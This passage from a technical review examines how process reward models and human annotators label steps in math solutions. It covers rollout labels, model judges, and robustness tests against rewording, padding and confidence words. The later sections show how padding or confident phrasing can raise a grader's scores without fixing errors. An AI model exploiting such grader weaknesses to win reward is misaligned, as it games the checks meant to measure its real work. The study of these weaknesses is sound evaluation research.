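| Correct or incorrect | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Logic error | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Computing error | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Expression error | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Liang and colleagues removed work by annotators who were less than 90% accurate and excluded answers with several independent errors that annotators couldn't put in order. Chu and colleagues first dropped a third of their questions for defects such as ambiguity or missing evidence. Both sets of figures therefore come from fairly clean material, and agreement on unfiltered traces would probably be lower.

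Pandit and colleagues report three rounds of agreement checks for Hard2Verify but no rate of agreement. The effort put into the labels is a reason to trust them, but without that rate, readers can't tell how many of the 1,860 steps labelers disagreed on.

### What the disputes are about

Only some of these disputes concern whether a statement is true. People rarely disagree about arithmetic on easy problems, as the 0.91 for computing errors suggests. The drop to 0.70 on challenging problems may partly reflect uncertainty about which category an error belongs to. MathDebugger classes a mistake in setting up an equation as a logic error and a mistake in solving it as a computing error, and the boundary is probably harder to find in a long derivation.

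Labeling instructions differ on how much detail a step needs. Suppose a proof handles one case in full and then states that the second follows by a similar argument. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to check whether the argument really carries over, and to pass the step if it does. Under OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K, the same step would be labeled bad if checking it took pencil and paper. Two careful annotators following these different instructions could therefore agree about the mathematics and still give the step opposite labels.

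Graders and people also disagree about how much detail a step needs. Pandit and colleagues examined the verdicts of one open model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it repeatedly accepted claims with too little support. In one olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators failed the step, but Seed-OSS-36B passed it. The step's flaw is one of substance, because a reader can't extend the proof to all inputs by routine work. Polished presentation may have helped the step pass, but the example doesn't test that.

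A missing case is also hard to label, because no single line contains it. OpenAI's instructions give the example of an attempt to solve x² + x = 0.

1. The equation is equivalent to x(x + 1) = 0.
2. If x is not 0, we can divide by x to get x + 1 = 0.
3. Answer: x = −1.

The solution overlooks x = 0, but the second line is true as written. Under OpenAI's rule, annotators mark the error in the last line, where the solver claims to have finished. Pandit and colleagues also fail the last line when the whole proof misses a case, but if only an intermediate result misses one, they fail the step that states that result. Without such a rule, an annotator could reasonably blame the second line for not mentioning x = 0.

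Labellers can also disagree about whether a step is relevant. A model asked for the last digit of 2^10000 might begin by listing 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4, 2³ = 8 and further powers. OpenAI told labellers to mark the first few lines great, but to switch to okay once the model kept listing powers without identifying the pattern. It suggested that switching anywhere from 2⁶ to 2¹⁰ might be reasonable. Two labellers who switch at opposite ends of that range will disagree about several correct lines while both following the instructions. This disagreement can be harmless, since Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral (okay) steps as positive when scoring solutions.

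Finally, people can disagree because of how a solution is divided into steps. If the model in the odd-number example had written "There are nine of them, with an average of 10" on one line, the false count and the true average would share a label. Models' line breaks were too inconsistent for uniform annotation, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide every solution again without changing its content. This makes labels easier to compare, but the annotators never saw the original layouts, so ProcessBench can't show how layout affects human judgment.

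### Mathematicians judging proofs

Better-trained annotators might still disagree over detail, because research mathematicians do too. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 of them whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof.

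Mathematicians who accepted the proof usually kept their verdict when the researchers showed them a reason that others had given for rejecting it. It seems that many understood the objection but thought it too minor to make the proof invalid, rather than simply having missed a flaw.

Weber, who had worked on that study, later found more agreement in a study with Czocher, *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (2019). They asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that many of their colleagues might not share their judgment.

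The two studies are compatible, since experts who agree about most ordinary proofs can still disagree about one with a contentious step. The later result matters more for unconventional derivations, because experts disagreed most about the arguments that looked least like standard proofs. The L-shaped strips in the first section are close to a visual argument, so annotators might also disagree about them. But a visual argument differs from a standard proof in method as well as appearance, so the study can't show that appearance caused the disagreement.

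### How much of the disagreement comes from format

We can't estimate from the studies above how much presentation affects people's labels, because none of them had people label the same argument presented in two ways, with its validity unchanged. If annotators disagree more about dense olympiad proofs than about short word problems, the cause could be the density, the mathematics or both.

There is better evidence that format affects the labels themselves. OpenAI's instructions defined a good step partly by how easy it is to check. In MathDebugger, 61 of the 610 incorrect answers have only an expression error, meaning the method and calculations are right but the writing is non-standard or incomplete. Some of those answers may omit something a reader needs, so 10% is an upper estimate of the share that annotators failed for format alone.

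Annotators also agreed about expression errors at least as well as about logic errors, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.81 against 0.80 and 0.78, although the figure for simple problems rests on only 15 answers. People can evidently agree to penalise presentation, so high agreement doesn't show that a label is about substance. Low agreement doesn't show that a label is about presentation either, since experts can disagree about a step purely because its mathematics is hard.

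Human labels for elementary mathematics are probably reliable enough to train and test graders, provided there is a clear rule for what happens after the first error. The first three ProcessBench annotators were unanimous on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school solutions that stayed in the benchmark, and MathDebugger's kappa for simple answers was 0.87. The steps are short, there are few standard ways to write them, and a reader can fill in any gap at once. But the first three ProcessBench annotators disagreed on a third of the flawed solutions that stayed in, so labels are less reliable for locating an error than for detecting one.

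On harder problems, adjudication produces a single label without resolving why annotators disagreed. If an adjudicator wants more detail than most mathematicians would, every grader tested on the data will be judged by that preference. Discarding disputed solutions, as Zheng and colleagues did, avoids this but probably makes the benchmark less representative, because unusual or terse derivations seem especially likely to cause disagreement. If benchmarks published each annotator's labels, researchers could check whether graders make most of their errors on the steps annotators disagree on.

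## How automatic labels can mark a valid step wrong

Human grading is slow, so many developers label steps automatically. They either test whether a model can finish the solution from each step or ask a model to judge the step. Both methods can mark a valid step wrong, but for different reasons.

### Labelling a step by what happens next

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To measure it, they cut a solution off after the step and have a model, the completer, write N different endings. They then compare each final answer with the known one and turn the results into a label in one of two ways:

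hard label = 1 if at least one of the N completions reaches the known answer, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of completions that reach the known answer) / N

They labelled about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems, using eight completions per step, and trained their PRM on hard labels.

Suppose a completer was trained on many series exercises but almost no arguments that use grids. It gets two partial solutions to the odd-number sum.

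| Step | Valid? | Completions that reach 100 | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cut a 10-by-10 grid into a corner square and nine L-shaped strips." | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 (bad) | 0 |
| "There are nine odd numbers from 1 to 19." | No | 5 of 8 | 1 (good) | 0.625 |

In the grid solution, the completer miscounts the squares in the strips every time. In the other solution, it recounts the terms and corrects the mistake in five completions. A current model would get this sum right either way, but the same thing can happen on any problem near the limit of the completer's ability.

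The procedure compares only final answers, so a step's wording can affect its label only by changing what the completer writes next. But the PRM trained on these labels gets only the text as input. If unfamiliar methods often get bad labels, the PRM can learn to give unfamiliar-looking steps low scores.

Suppose we sample N completions from a step, and each succeeds independently with probability c. The step then gets a good hard label with probability 1 − (1 − c)^N.

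| Chance that one completion succeeds (c) | Good label with 8 completions | Good label with 64 completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 83% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99.6% | Nearly 100% |

With more completions, a valid step that the completer can rarely finish from is more likely to be marked correct, but so is a false step that it can occasionally repair. This fits the results of Wang and colleagues, who labelled 160 steps from grade-school math problems by hand. Hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four completions and less often with more, which they attributed to false positives.

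Soft labels don't solve the problem. With enough completions they converge to c, but a valid step and a false one can have the same c. With only eight completions they are also noisy. If c is 0.5, the label will usually fall between 0.25 and 0.75. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticises standard PRM training for treating this rough estimate as the true probability.

Rollout labels are still more accurate than some alternatives. Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that passes a step if its number matches one in a reference solution, which directly penalises any other route. The rule's labels matched their hand labels 75% of the time, compared with 85% for rollouts from a 13-billion-parameter completer.

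### How much the label depends on the completer

Whether a step is valid doesn't depend on which model finishes the solution, so two completers should give the step the same label. Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 solutions, using a Qwen model and a Llama model that they had fine-tuned on the same data. The two completers gave the same hard label to only 79% of steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions. Wang and colleagues found that a completer's labels were markedly worse if it hadn't been trained on the questions it was labelling.

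In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human labels on part of PRM800K. Across seven completers, the hard labels matched the human ones on 61% to 67% of steps. A larger completer did not necessarily help, since labels from a general model with 32 billion parameters matched the human labels slightly less often than those from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

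This is far below the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*, partly because the problems are harder. Some of the mismatches may come from the human labels. Under PRM800K's instructions, labelers fail a valid step if checking it takes pencil and paper, but a completer might easily reach the correct answer from that step.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence about where the errors fall. They ran eight rollouts from each step of the solutions in ProcessBench and compared the first step from which no rollout succeeded with the first error that humans had marked. They also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times from scratch. Rollouts placed the first error too early mainly on problems that the completer rarely solved. They placed it too late when the completer repaired a mistake. For the stronger Qwen model, this happened mostly on problems it usually solved.

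Rollouts therefore mark valid steps wrong mostly where the completer is weak. Ding and colleagues sorted problems by difficulty, not by solution method, so they didn't show that valid steps are mislabeled more often when the method is rare. They probably are, because a completer can be good at solving a problem but bad at finishing an unusual solution to it.

A wrong label early in a solution can also remove every later step from the PRM's training data. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, the Qwen team at Alibaba deleted all steps after the first one labeled wrong. If the first step of the grid solution got 0 out of 8, the PRM would train on that step, labeled wrong, and on none of the valid steps after it.

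Faster labelling can make this problem worse. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025), which introduces a system called URSA for problems with images, uses binary search to find the first error. It runs rollouts from the middle step, then searches the later half if any succeed and the earlier half if none do. This takes far fewer rollouts than testing every step, but if every rollout from a valid middle step happens to fail, the search places the first error at that step or before it.

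### The same solutions with different labels

The Qwen team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on labels from rollouts, a model judge and humans. The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, so comparing those two isolates the effect of the labels. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model that the team prompted to check each step.

| Labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench average | Olympiad: errors located | Olympiad: correct solutions passed |
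|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Wang and colleagues' data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Model judge, same data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The last two columns are for OlympiadBench, one of ProcessBench's two olympiad-level sets. Replacing rollout labels with judge labels, with nothing else changed, raised the share of correct solutions that the PRM passed from 41% to 97%. The PRM trained on judge labels also located about twice as many errors, so it wasn't simply more lenient. This is strong evidence that training on rollout labels can make a PRM reject valid work on hard problems, though it doesn't show whether the rejected solutions were unconventional.

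Because errors compound over many steps, a PRM that passed 91.5% of valid steps could still pass only 41% of ten-step solutions.

Rollout labels don't always make a PRM too strict. The PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' data passed most correct solutions but located almost no errors, probably because it passed nearly everything on problems harder than those it was trained on.

In the best-of-8 test, the ranking was almost reversed. Rollout labels on the team's own data did best and human labels came third, although the differences were small and all four PRMs did worse than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The team attributes this to best-of-N checking only the final answer. If the only right answer among eight solutions comes from a flawed argument, a PRM that misses the flaw and picks that solution gets full credit, while one that spots the flaw and picks another solution gets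 none.

The team tested how often PRMs miss such flaws, using the ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels identified the error in 1.2% of the 259 solutions from Omni-MATH, and the one trained on PRM800K did so in 28.2%. The team also found that, for several public PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step in over 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were often working much like outcome graders.

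To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the judge agreed on where its first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on them did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team then filtered a larger set of three million solutions down to 1.5 million. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM passed 85.5% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and located 55.7% of the errors.

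When the completer can't finish a valid but unusual solution, the rollouts mark a valid step as wrong. If the judge marks the solution as valid, the filter removes it, so the PRM doesn't learn the false label but doesn't learn that the method is valid either. If the judge marks the same step as wrong, the filter keeps the false label, which now appears confirmed.

### Repairing rollout labels

Later work mostly tries to improve the labels that rollouts produce, and it has been better at removing false positives than false negatives. Xie and colleagues had a language model read each successful completion and discount it if the completion explicitly corrected the step being graded. In the example above, this would lower the false count's score from 5 out of 8 to 0. Agreement with human labels rose to between 67% and 71%, depending on the completer and the judge.

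This check can't help the grid solution, which has no successful completions to examine. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a failed completion doesn't show whether the earlier step caused the failure, so they added a training stage in which the PRM rescores its own training data. The new score replaces any label that differs greatly from it. This can correct a valid step's label only if the PRM already scores the step highly, which seems least likely for an unfamiliar method.

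Their results support this. The two fixes together raised the average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 57.4. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors located rose from 12.6% to 35.8%, but the share of correct solutions passed barely changed, from 60.1% to 60.5%. One of their examples of a rescued valid step is also doubtful. The step converts 212 from base 3 and gets the right answer, 23, but as printed it writes "+1" where it needs "+2", so the original PRM's score of 40 out of 100 may have been reasonable.

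For steps just before the supposed first error, Ding and colleagues correct for weak completers by dividing the soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem from scratch 25% of the time and succeeds in 2 of 8 completions from a step, the step's label rises from 0.25 to 1.

This adjusts for hard problems but not for rare methods. If a completer always solves the odd-number sum by averaging but finishes the grid solution only once in eight attempts, the label stays at 0.125. A score of 0 out of 8 stays at 0 on any problem.

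Their PRM averaged 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K. But it accepted only 47.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, while the PRM800K model accepted 87.3%, so it had far more false negatives despite the similar average.

Discarding weak positives, which are steps labelled good despite very few successful completions, is also risky. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that these steps behave like mislabelled ones because the completions often succeed by accident, for example by correcting an error later. But a valid step in an unfamiliar method could also have few successful completions. When the Qwen team raised the number of successes needed for a good label, both best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench scores fell.

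Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, do without the completer. They reuse the *Math-Shepherd* solutions but throw away the step labels, keeping only whether each final answer was right. Their PRM estimates the probability p_t that the solution contains an error by step t. Training then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

predicted chance of a wrong answer = Σ w_t p_t, where w_t ∝ exp(p_t/α)

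A small α puts most of the weight on the highest error probability. Using only the highest probability turned the PRM into an outcome grader that gave meaningful scores only at the last step, so Jia and colleagues gave the others a little weight too. Their PRM outperformed others trained from final answers.

Counting every solution with the right answer as error-free throughout avoids penalizing unconventional derivations that another model couldn't have finished, but it also hides the errors in flawed solutions that reach the right answer.

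### Asking a model to judge the step

A model judge reads the problem and solution and labels each step. It can recognise that a rare method is valid even if it couldn't have completed the solution itself. But unlike the rollout procedure, it reads the prose, so its labels can depend directly on style.

Judges also differ widely in quality. Yang and colleagues had people with university degrees check labels from three models. The checkers approved 67% of GPT-4o's labels, 73% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 96% of those from o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. They saw each model's explanation along with its verdict, so they could have approved a wrong label because the explanation was persuasive.

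A judge prompt from the URSA project looks like a clear case of grading by tone. It requires solutions to be "free of any elements of doubt or speculative reasoning" and lists "let us assume" among the phrases to avoid. A judge that applied it literally would reject a standard proof by contradiction.

The developers used this prompt to filter the example solutions on which they fine-tuned URSA's base model, not to label steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash could see the right answer when it wrote or rewrote these solutions, and when it couldn't derive that answer, it sometimes wrote things like "we must trust the answer". Expressed doubt was therefore a reasonable warning sign. The prompt also ends with an instruction to decide only whether the solution's conclusion matches the standard answer, so it is unclear how strictly the judge applied the rule about tone.

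URSA's developers used rollouts to label the steps in about 553,000 solutions that reached wrong answers. They marked every step correct in another 180,000 that reached right answers. In a further 302,000, Gemini inserted a misreading of the image and marked every later step wrong.

The checking prompt is therefore not evidence that URSA's PRM learned to fail hesitant steps. It could have had an indirect effect, because the PRM started from the base model trained on the filtered solutions, and that model also generated the solutions for the rollouts. For both reasons, the PRM would have been exposed to little hedged but valid reasoning.

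URSA marked every step after an inserted misreading as wrong, which creates false negatives if the model later corrects itself. Yang and colleagues instead told their judge to mark a later step wrong if it builds on the error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. They also told it not to "be misled by the description of the solution steps".

In their published example, a model has to find which of five runners has the second-highest average speed. In step 5 it divides 4 by 2.5 and gets 0.625, which puts the wrong runner second. In steps 6 to 8 it ranks the runners and rechecks the figures without catching the mistake. In step 9 it notices that the result should be 1.6, and it then reaches the right answer. The judge failed steps 5 to 8 and passed steps 9 to 11. First-error labelling would have left steps 6 to 11 unlabelled.

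Given 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the PRM trained this way chose one with the right answer for 81.6% of problems, compared with 77.8% for the best other PRM tested. Some of that gain came simply from using a judge. PRMs trained on the same solutions, about a million steps in all, scored 78.6% with judge labels and 76.0% with rollout labels.

To isolate the effect of labelling past the first error, Yang and colleagues trained another PRM on the same solutions cut off at that point. It scored 78.0% on MATH-500, compared with 79.2% for the PRM trained on the full labels. When they added enough cut-off solutions to match the number of labels, the PRM trained on cut-off solutions also reached 79.2%. On the harder AIME 2024, the PRM trained on the full labels still scored higher, 23.3% to 16.7%, but that is a difference of only two problems out of 30. Labelling past the first error gets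 more training data from each solution, but there is little evidence yet that the extra labels improve a PRM in ways that more labels up to the first error wouldn't.

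## Controlled tests that change the style or the logic

Faulty labels give a PRM the chance to learn format instead of substance, but they don't show that it did. A more direct test is to edit a trace so that only its style or only its logic changes, and then compare scores:

change in score = score of the edited trace − score of the original trace

In the odd-number problem, rewriting "The series has ten terms" as "Counting them, we get ten terms" should leave the score the same, while changing "ten" to "nine" should lower it. Researchers need both edits because a grader that gave every trace 0.9 would pass the first test perfectly.

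A logic edit also requires deciding whether to change the lines that follow to match. Suppose the edit changes a count of ten terms to nine. If the trace still multiplies ten by ten afterward, a grader can catch the error by comparing the two lines. If the trace is changed to multiply nine by ten, the lines agree, and the grader has to count the terms itself. A falling score is therefore weaker evidence of real checking in the first case than in the second.

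### Inserting flaws into correct solutions

For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert one of eight kinds of flaw. In one example, the original solution converts 1,000,000 lire to $1,250, and the edited version adds an invented 10% transaction fee to get $1,375. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions, including 165 correct ones from another model, and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and approved over 92% of the edits, so up to 8% may have a faulty label.

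The table shows the share of flawed steps that each grader flagged. The graders are the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (which Agrawal and colleagues call Qwen-PRM-7B) and GPT-4o, prompted to act as a grader.

| Inserted flaw | Qwen PRM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 3.5% | 70.4% |
| Circular reasoning | 16.3% | 66.2% |
| False statement | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Contradiction with another step | 37.6% | 74.3% |
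| Rule that doesn't apply here | 39.1% | 80.4% |
| False statement made confidently | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Missing condition | 18.1% | 34.7% |
| Subtle trap | 37.3% | 39.3% |

The first row shouldn't count against the Qwen PRM. A redundant step, such as repeating a division, is true and harmless, so a grader that checks validity should pass it. GPT-4o flagged far more of these steps, but in the same solutions it also failed a third of the steps that had nothing wrong with them.

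This labelling choice explains little of the Qwen PRM's overall result. The model passed 69% of the steps that the benchmark counts as wrong. Excluding redundant steps lowers that figure to about 66%. Also excluding circular reasoning, which Song and colleagues treat as a form of redundancy, lowers it to about 62%.

Apart from redundancy and circularity, both graders did worst when a solution overlooked a condition. One example asks for the solutions of (√(x − 3))² = 5. The solver treats this as |x − 3| = 5 and gets x = 8 and x = −2, but −2 would put a negative number under the square root. Every line after the first is routine algebra. The flaw is an omission, and human annotators also find omissions hard to assign to a line.

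The flaws inserted in PRMBench sometimes change the wording along with the logic. One flawed line in the published examples begins "Incorrectly substitute", so a grader could flag the error from the word "Incorrectly" alone. In another example, a solver needs a product of sines but introduces the formula for a sum. The line stating that formula is labeled "wrong", although the formula is correct. PRMBench therefore tests error detection broadly but does not cleanly separate format from substance.

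*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), a later benchmark, sorts its tests by reasoning pattern instead.

### Several solutions, and confident errors

Two of PRMBench's tests seem to address format directly. The first checks whether a grader accepts several correct solutions to the same problem, which is close to testing whether it treats unconventional derivations fairly. The 165 solutions it uses have no wrong steps, so a grader could get a nearly perfect score by passing everything. MetaMath-13B, a language model that flagged only 6% of wrong steps in the whole benchmark, scored 99.5, while the human volunteers scored 96.2.

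The two solutions in the published pair also use the same method. Three pencils and an eraser cost $1.24, five pencils and an eraser cost $1.82, and the task is to find the price of a pencil. Both solutions subtract one equation from the other. The second also converts dollars to cents, explains more and checks its answer. A high score on such pairs shows that a grader tolerates a longer write-up, but it is only weak evidence that the grader would accept a different method.

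The second test inserts false statements made with unwarranted confidence. The Qwen PRM flagged 60.5% of these steps, compared with 43.3% of ordinary false statements. The confident tone may not explain this difference, because the confident errors also appear later, first occurring at step 11.4 on average, compared with step 8.0 for the ordinary ones. Song and colleagues found that several PRMs catch later errors more often.

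The example is also an odd illustration of confidence. After correctly finding $1,250, the solver writes, "Actually, after a closer look", changes the answer to $12,500 and adds, "I must have miscalculated earlier." A grader could catch the contradiction without responding to tone. To measure the effect of confidence, Song and colleagues would have needed to include the same false statement in a neutral tone for comparison, but the benchmark has no such pairs.

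### How often graders pass right and wrong steps

Agrawal and colleagues compare five graders on PRMBench. ThinkPRM and GenPRM write a critique before giving a verdict, while ReasonEval and the Qwen PRM output a score directly. The last column is the pass rate for correct steps divided by the pass rate for wrong ones, as in the odds formula from the theory section.

| Grader | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps passed | A pass multiplies the odds of a correct step by |
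|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |

ReasonEval and the Qwen PRM pass most steps, both correct and incorrect. GenPRM fails almost half of the correct steps, but a pass from it is as informative as one from GPT-4o. If errors were independent, the Qwen PRM would pass every step of a correct ten-step solution about 62% of the time, and GenPRM would do so about 0.2% of the time.

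A developer can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing the passing score, so each row describes a grader at one setting. Song and colleagues also tested Skywork-PRM-7B, but its figures are less usable because it passes 88.5% of correct steps in one of their tables and 30.1% in another.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that standard training on mostly correct steps makes PRMs reward fluency and local plausibility. High false-positive rates alone don't prove this, since a grader that was bad at mathematics would have them too.

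### Removing or changing the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) edited the input in six ways and measured how far the score moved in either direction. Most of their tests used Skywork-1.5B, a small PRM, and took its score for the last step.

Removing the question had little effect on scores. Replacing it with a different question had a larger effect, and changing the numbers in the question had a larger one still, especially on grade-school problems. Cutting solution steps also had large effects, and deleting everything but the final answer had the largest.

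They then checked whether the edits affected best-of-N accuracy. The table gives the average across four sets of math problems. Skywork-1.5B chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and a PRM based on Llama 3.1 chose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the grader received | Skywork-1.5B | Llama PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
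| No question | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| First half of the steps removed | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| Last half of the steps removed | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| A different question | 65.4% | 23.2% |
| No grader, one solution | 64.4% | 24.8% |

Both PRMs kept about four-fifths of their benefit without the question. The Llama PRM improved accuracy by 8.2 points with the question and 6.3 without it. When it was given the wrong question, its choices were worse than taking a single solution.

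Xu and colleagues conclude that these graders check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it solves the problem. The results only partly support this, because solutions often restate the question. A reader who saw only "3p + e = 1.24 and 5p + e = 1.82" could work out most of the pencil problem and check the algebra. Removing the question should therefore make little difference to a competent grader too, except where the solver misread the question.

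The response to changed numbers is also reasonable, since the old solution no longer answers the new question. But it doesn't require much mathematics: if the question gives 8 miles and the solution starts from 3 miles, comparing the two numbers is enough to detect the mismatch.

Cutting steps usually changes a solution's substance. Removing the first half leaves a solution that uses quantities without deriving them, and removing the second half leaves it unfinished. Removing the second half also changes which step comes last, which complicates scoring by the last step. None of these edits changes the style of a complete, valid solution, so Xu and colleagues' tests show what information the graders use but not whether writing style affects their scores.

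### Rewording compared with false assumptions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit to traces from ProcessBench, four meant to preserve the meaning and four meant to break the logic. One rewording changes "Compute the sum of the first three terms" to "Add the initial three numbers together". Another edit inserts a false assumption that two numbers are both greater than 20, which the problem doesn't say.

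The tests used two models, the Qwen PRM and Skywork-7B. A trace's score was that of its lowest-scoring step for the Qwen PRM and that of its last step for Skywork-7B. The table gives the average change in score.

| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| False assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
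| Numbers changed in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

This is good evidence that word choice and wordiness have little effect on either grader's scores for ordinary traces. The changes were also consistent, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.08. An outcome grader that favoured long answers would have given different scores.

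Small score differences can still matter in training. At T = 0.05, the setting used in the theory section, a steady difference of 0.04 multiplies the odds of the favoured wording by about 2.2. But the averages don't point to a preference that a model could easily exploit, since adding words and removing them both lowered the score slightly. This may be because many traces already scored close to the maximum, so an edit could lower their scores more easily than raise them.

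The false assumptions separate the graders more, but some of the gap between −0.78 and −0.15 may come from how Tiwari and colleagues turned step scores into a trace score. Suppose every step of a trace scores 0.9, and a false assumption lowers one early step to 0.1. A trace score that uses the lowest step drops by 0.8, while one that uses the last step may not change. Skywork's scores also estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, and an unjustified assumption that the solver never uses may not affect that chance. Comparing the graders' scores for the edited step itself would be fairer.

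The results for mismatched questions conflict. Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork reliably penalises a trace paired with the wrong question, with most score changes near −0.8, and that the Qwen PRM largely fails to. But in their table of averages, the Qwen PRM's scores fall by 0.32 and Skywork's by only 0.20. If even half of Skywork's scores had fallen by 0.8 and the rest had not changed, its average change would have been −0.4. The text and the table can't both be right, so these data don't settle which grader is better at catching a mismatch.

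Validation was also uneven, because GPT-4o checked its own edits and people reviewed only the pairs whose scores changed by more than 0.5. A false assumption that didn't harm the argument would probably change the score only slightly, so people wouldn't review it and it would look like an error that the grader missed.

Tiwari and colleagues call current PRMs "fluency detectors". The edits alone don't justify that description, because changing the numbers lowered scores far more than any change of wording did. Their stronger evidence comes from models trained against these PRMs.

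### Padding, reordering and "clearly"

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, changed the number and order of steps, which the edits so far mostly leave alone. They had a Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems, inserted a plausible error into half of the solutions, and kept 4,687. They then made three edits that should leave validity unchanged, all shown in their short example.

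| Version | Steps |
|---|---|
| Original | First, a = 2 · 3 = 6. Independently, b = 5 − 1 = 4. Then a + b = 10. |
| Padding | The same steps, with "Let me restate: a is now defined" and a similar summary added |
| Reordering | The step for b comes before the step for a |
| Confidence words | "Clearly, a = 2 · 3 = 6", "By definition, b = 5 − 1 = 4", and so on |

Each trace's score was the mean of its step scores. The tests measured how much the correlation between a trace's score and whether its final answer was right fell, and the share of traces whose score rose by more than 10%.

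| Grader | Original correlation | Fall from padding | Fall from reordering | Fall from confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |

RLHFlow's PRM looks robust only because its scores were weakly related to correctness to begin with. A small Llama model, prompted to judge each solution as a whole, started at 0.340 and fell by at most 0.014.

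Adding confidence words reduced the correlation the least. This is better evidence about tone than PRMBench's test, because each trace is compared with a copy that lacks the added words. The words still raised 13.9% of the Qwen PRM's scores by more than 10%. They can also carry meaning. For example, "without loss of generality," which is on Shihab and colleagues' list, makes a claim that a careful grader might object to.

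Padding had its most striking effect on the Qwen PRM, where 47.6% of scores rose by more than 10%. The arithmetic of the mean explains how this can happen. Suppose a trace has k steps with an average score of r, and padding adds m steps with an average score of p. If the original steps keep their scores, the total goes from kr to kr + mp, and the number of steps from k to k + m. Subtracting the old mean from the new one gives

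change in mean score = m/(k + m) × (p − r)

Padding therefore raises the mean only if the added steps score above the trace's current mean. The flawed four-line trace in the first section had step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.70. Adding two harmless restatements that score 0.95 each raises the mean by 2/6 × 0.25, or about 0.08, to 0.78. The false step is still there, and the lowest score is still 0.20.

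A grader that catches errors can be especially vulnerable to this, because its low score on the false step pulls the mean down, and padding can then raise it. A trace whose steps all score 0.95 gains nothing from the same restatements. So the Qwen PRM's 47.6% doesn't necessarily mean that it scores padding higher than ordinary valid steps.

The formula omits the effect a restatement can have on the scores of later steps, since a PRM scores each step in the context of everything before it. With Math-Shepherd, padding lowered the average score by 0.027, yet 22.4% of scores rose by more than 10%. Inserting neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.012, about a tenth of the effect of restatements, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

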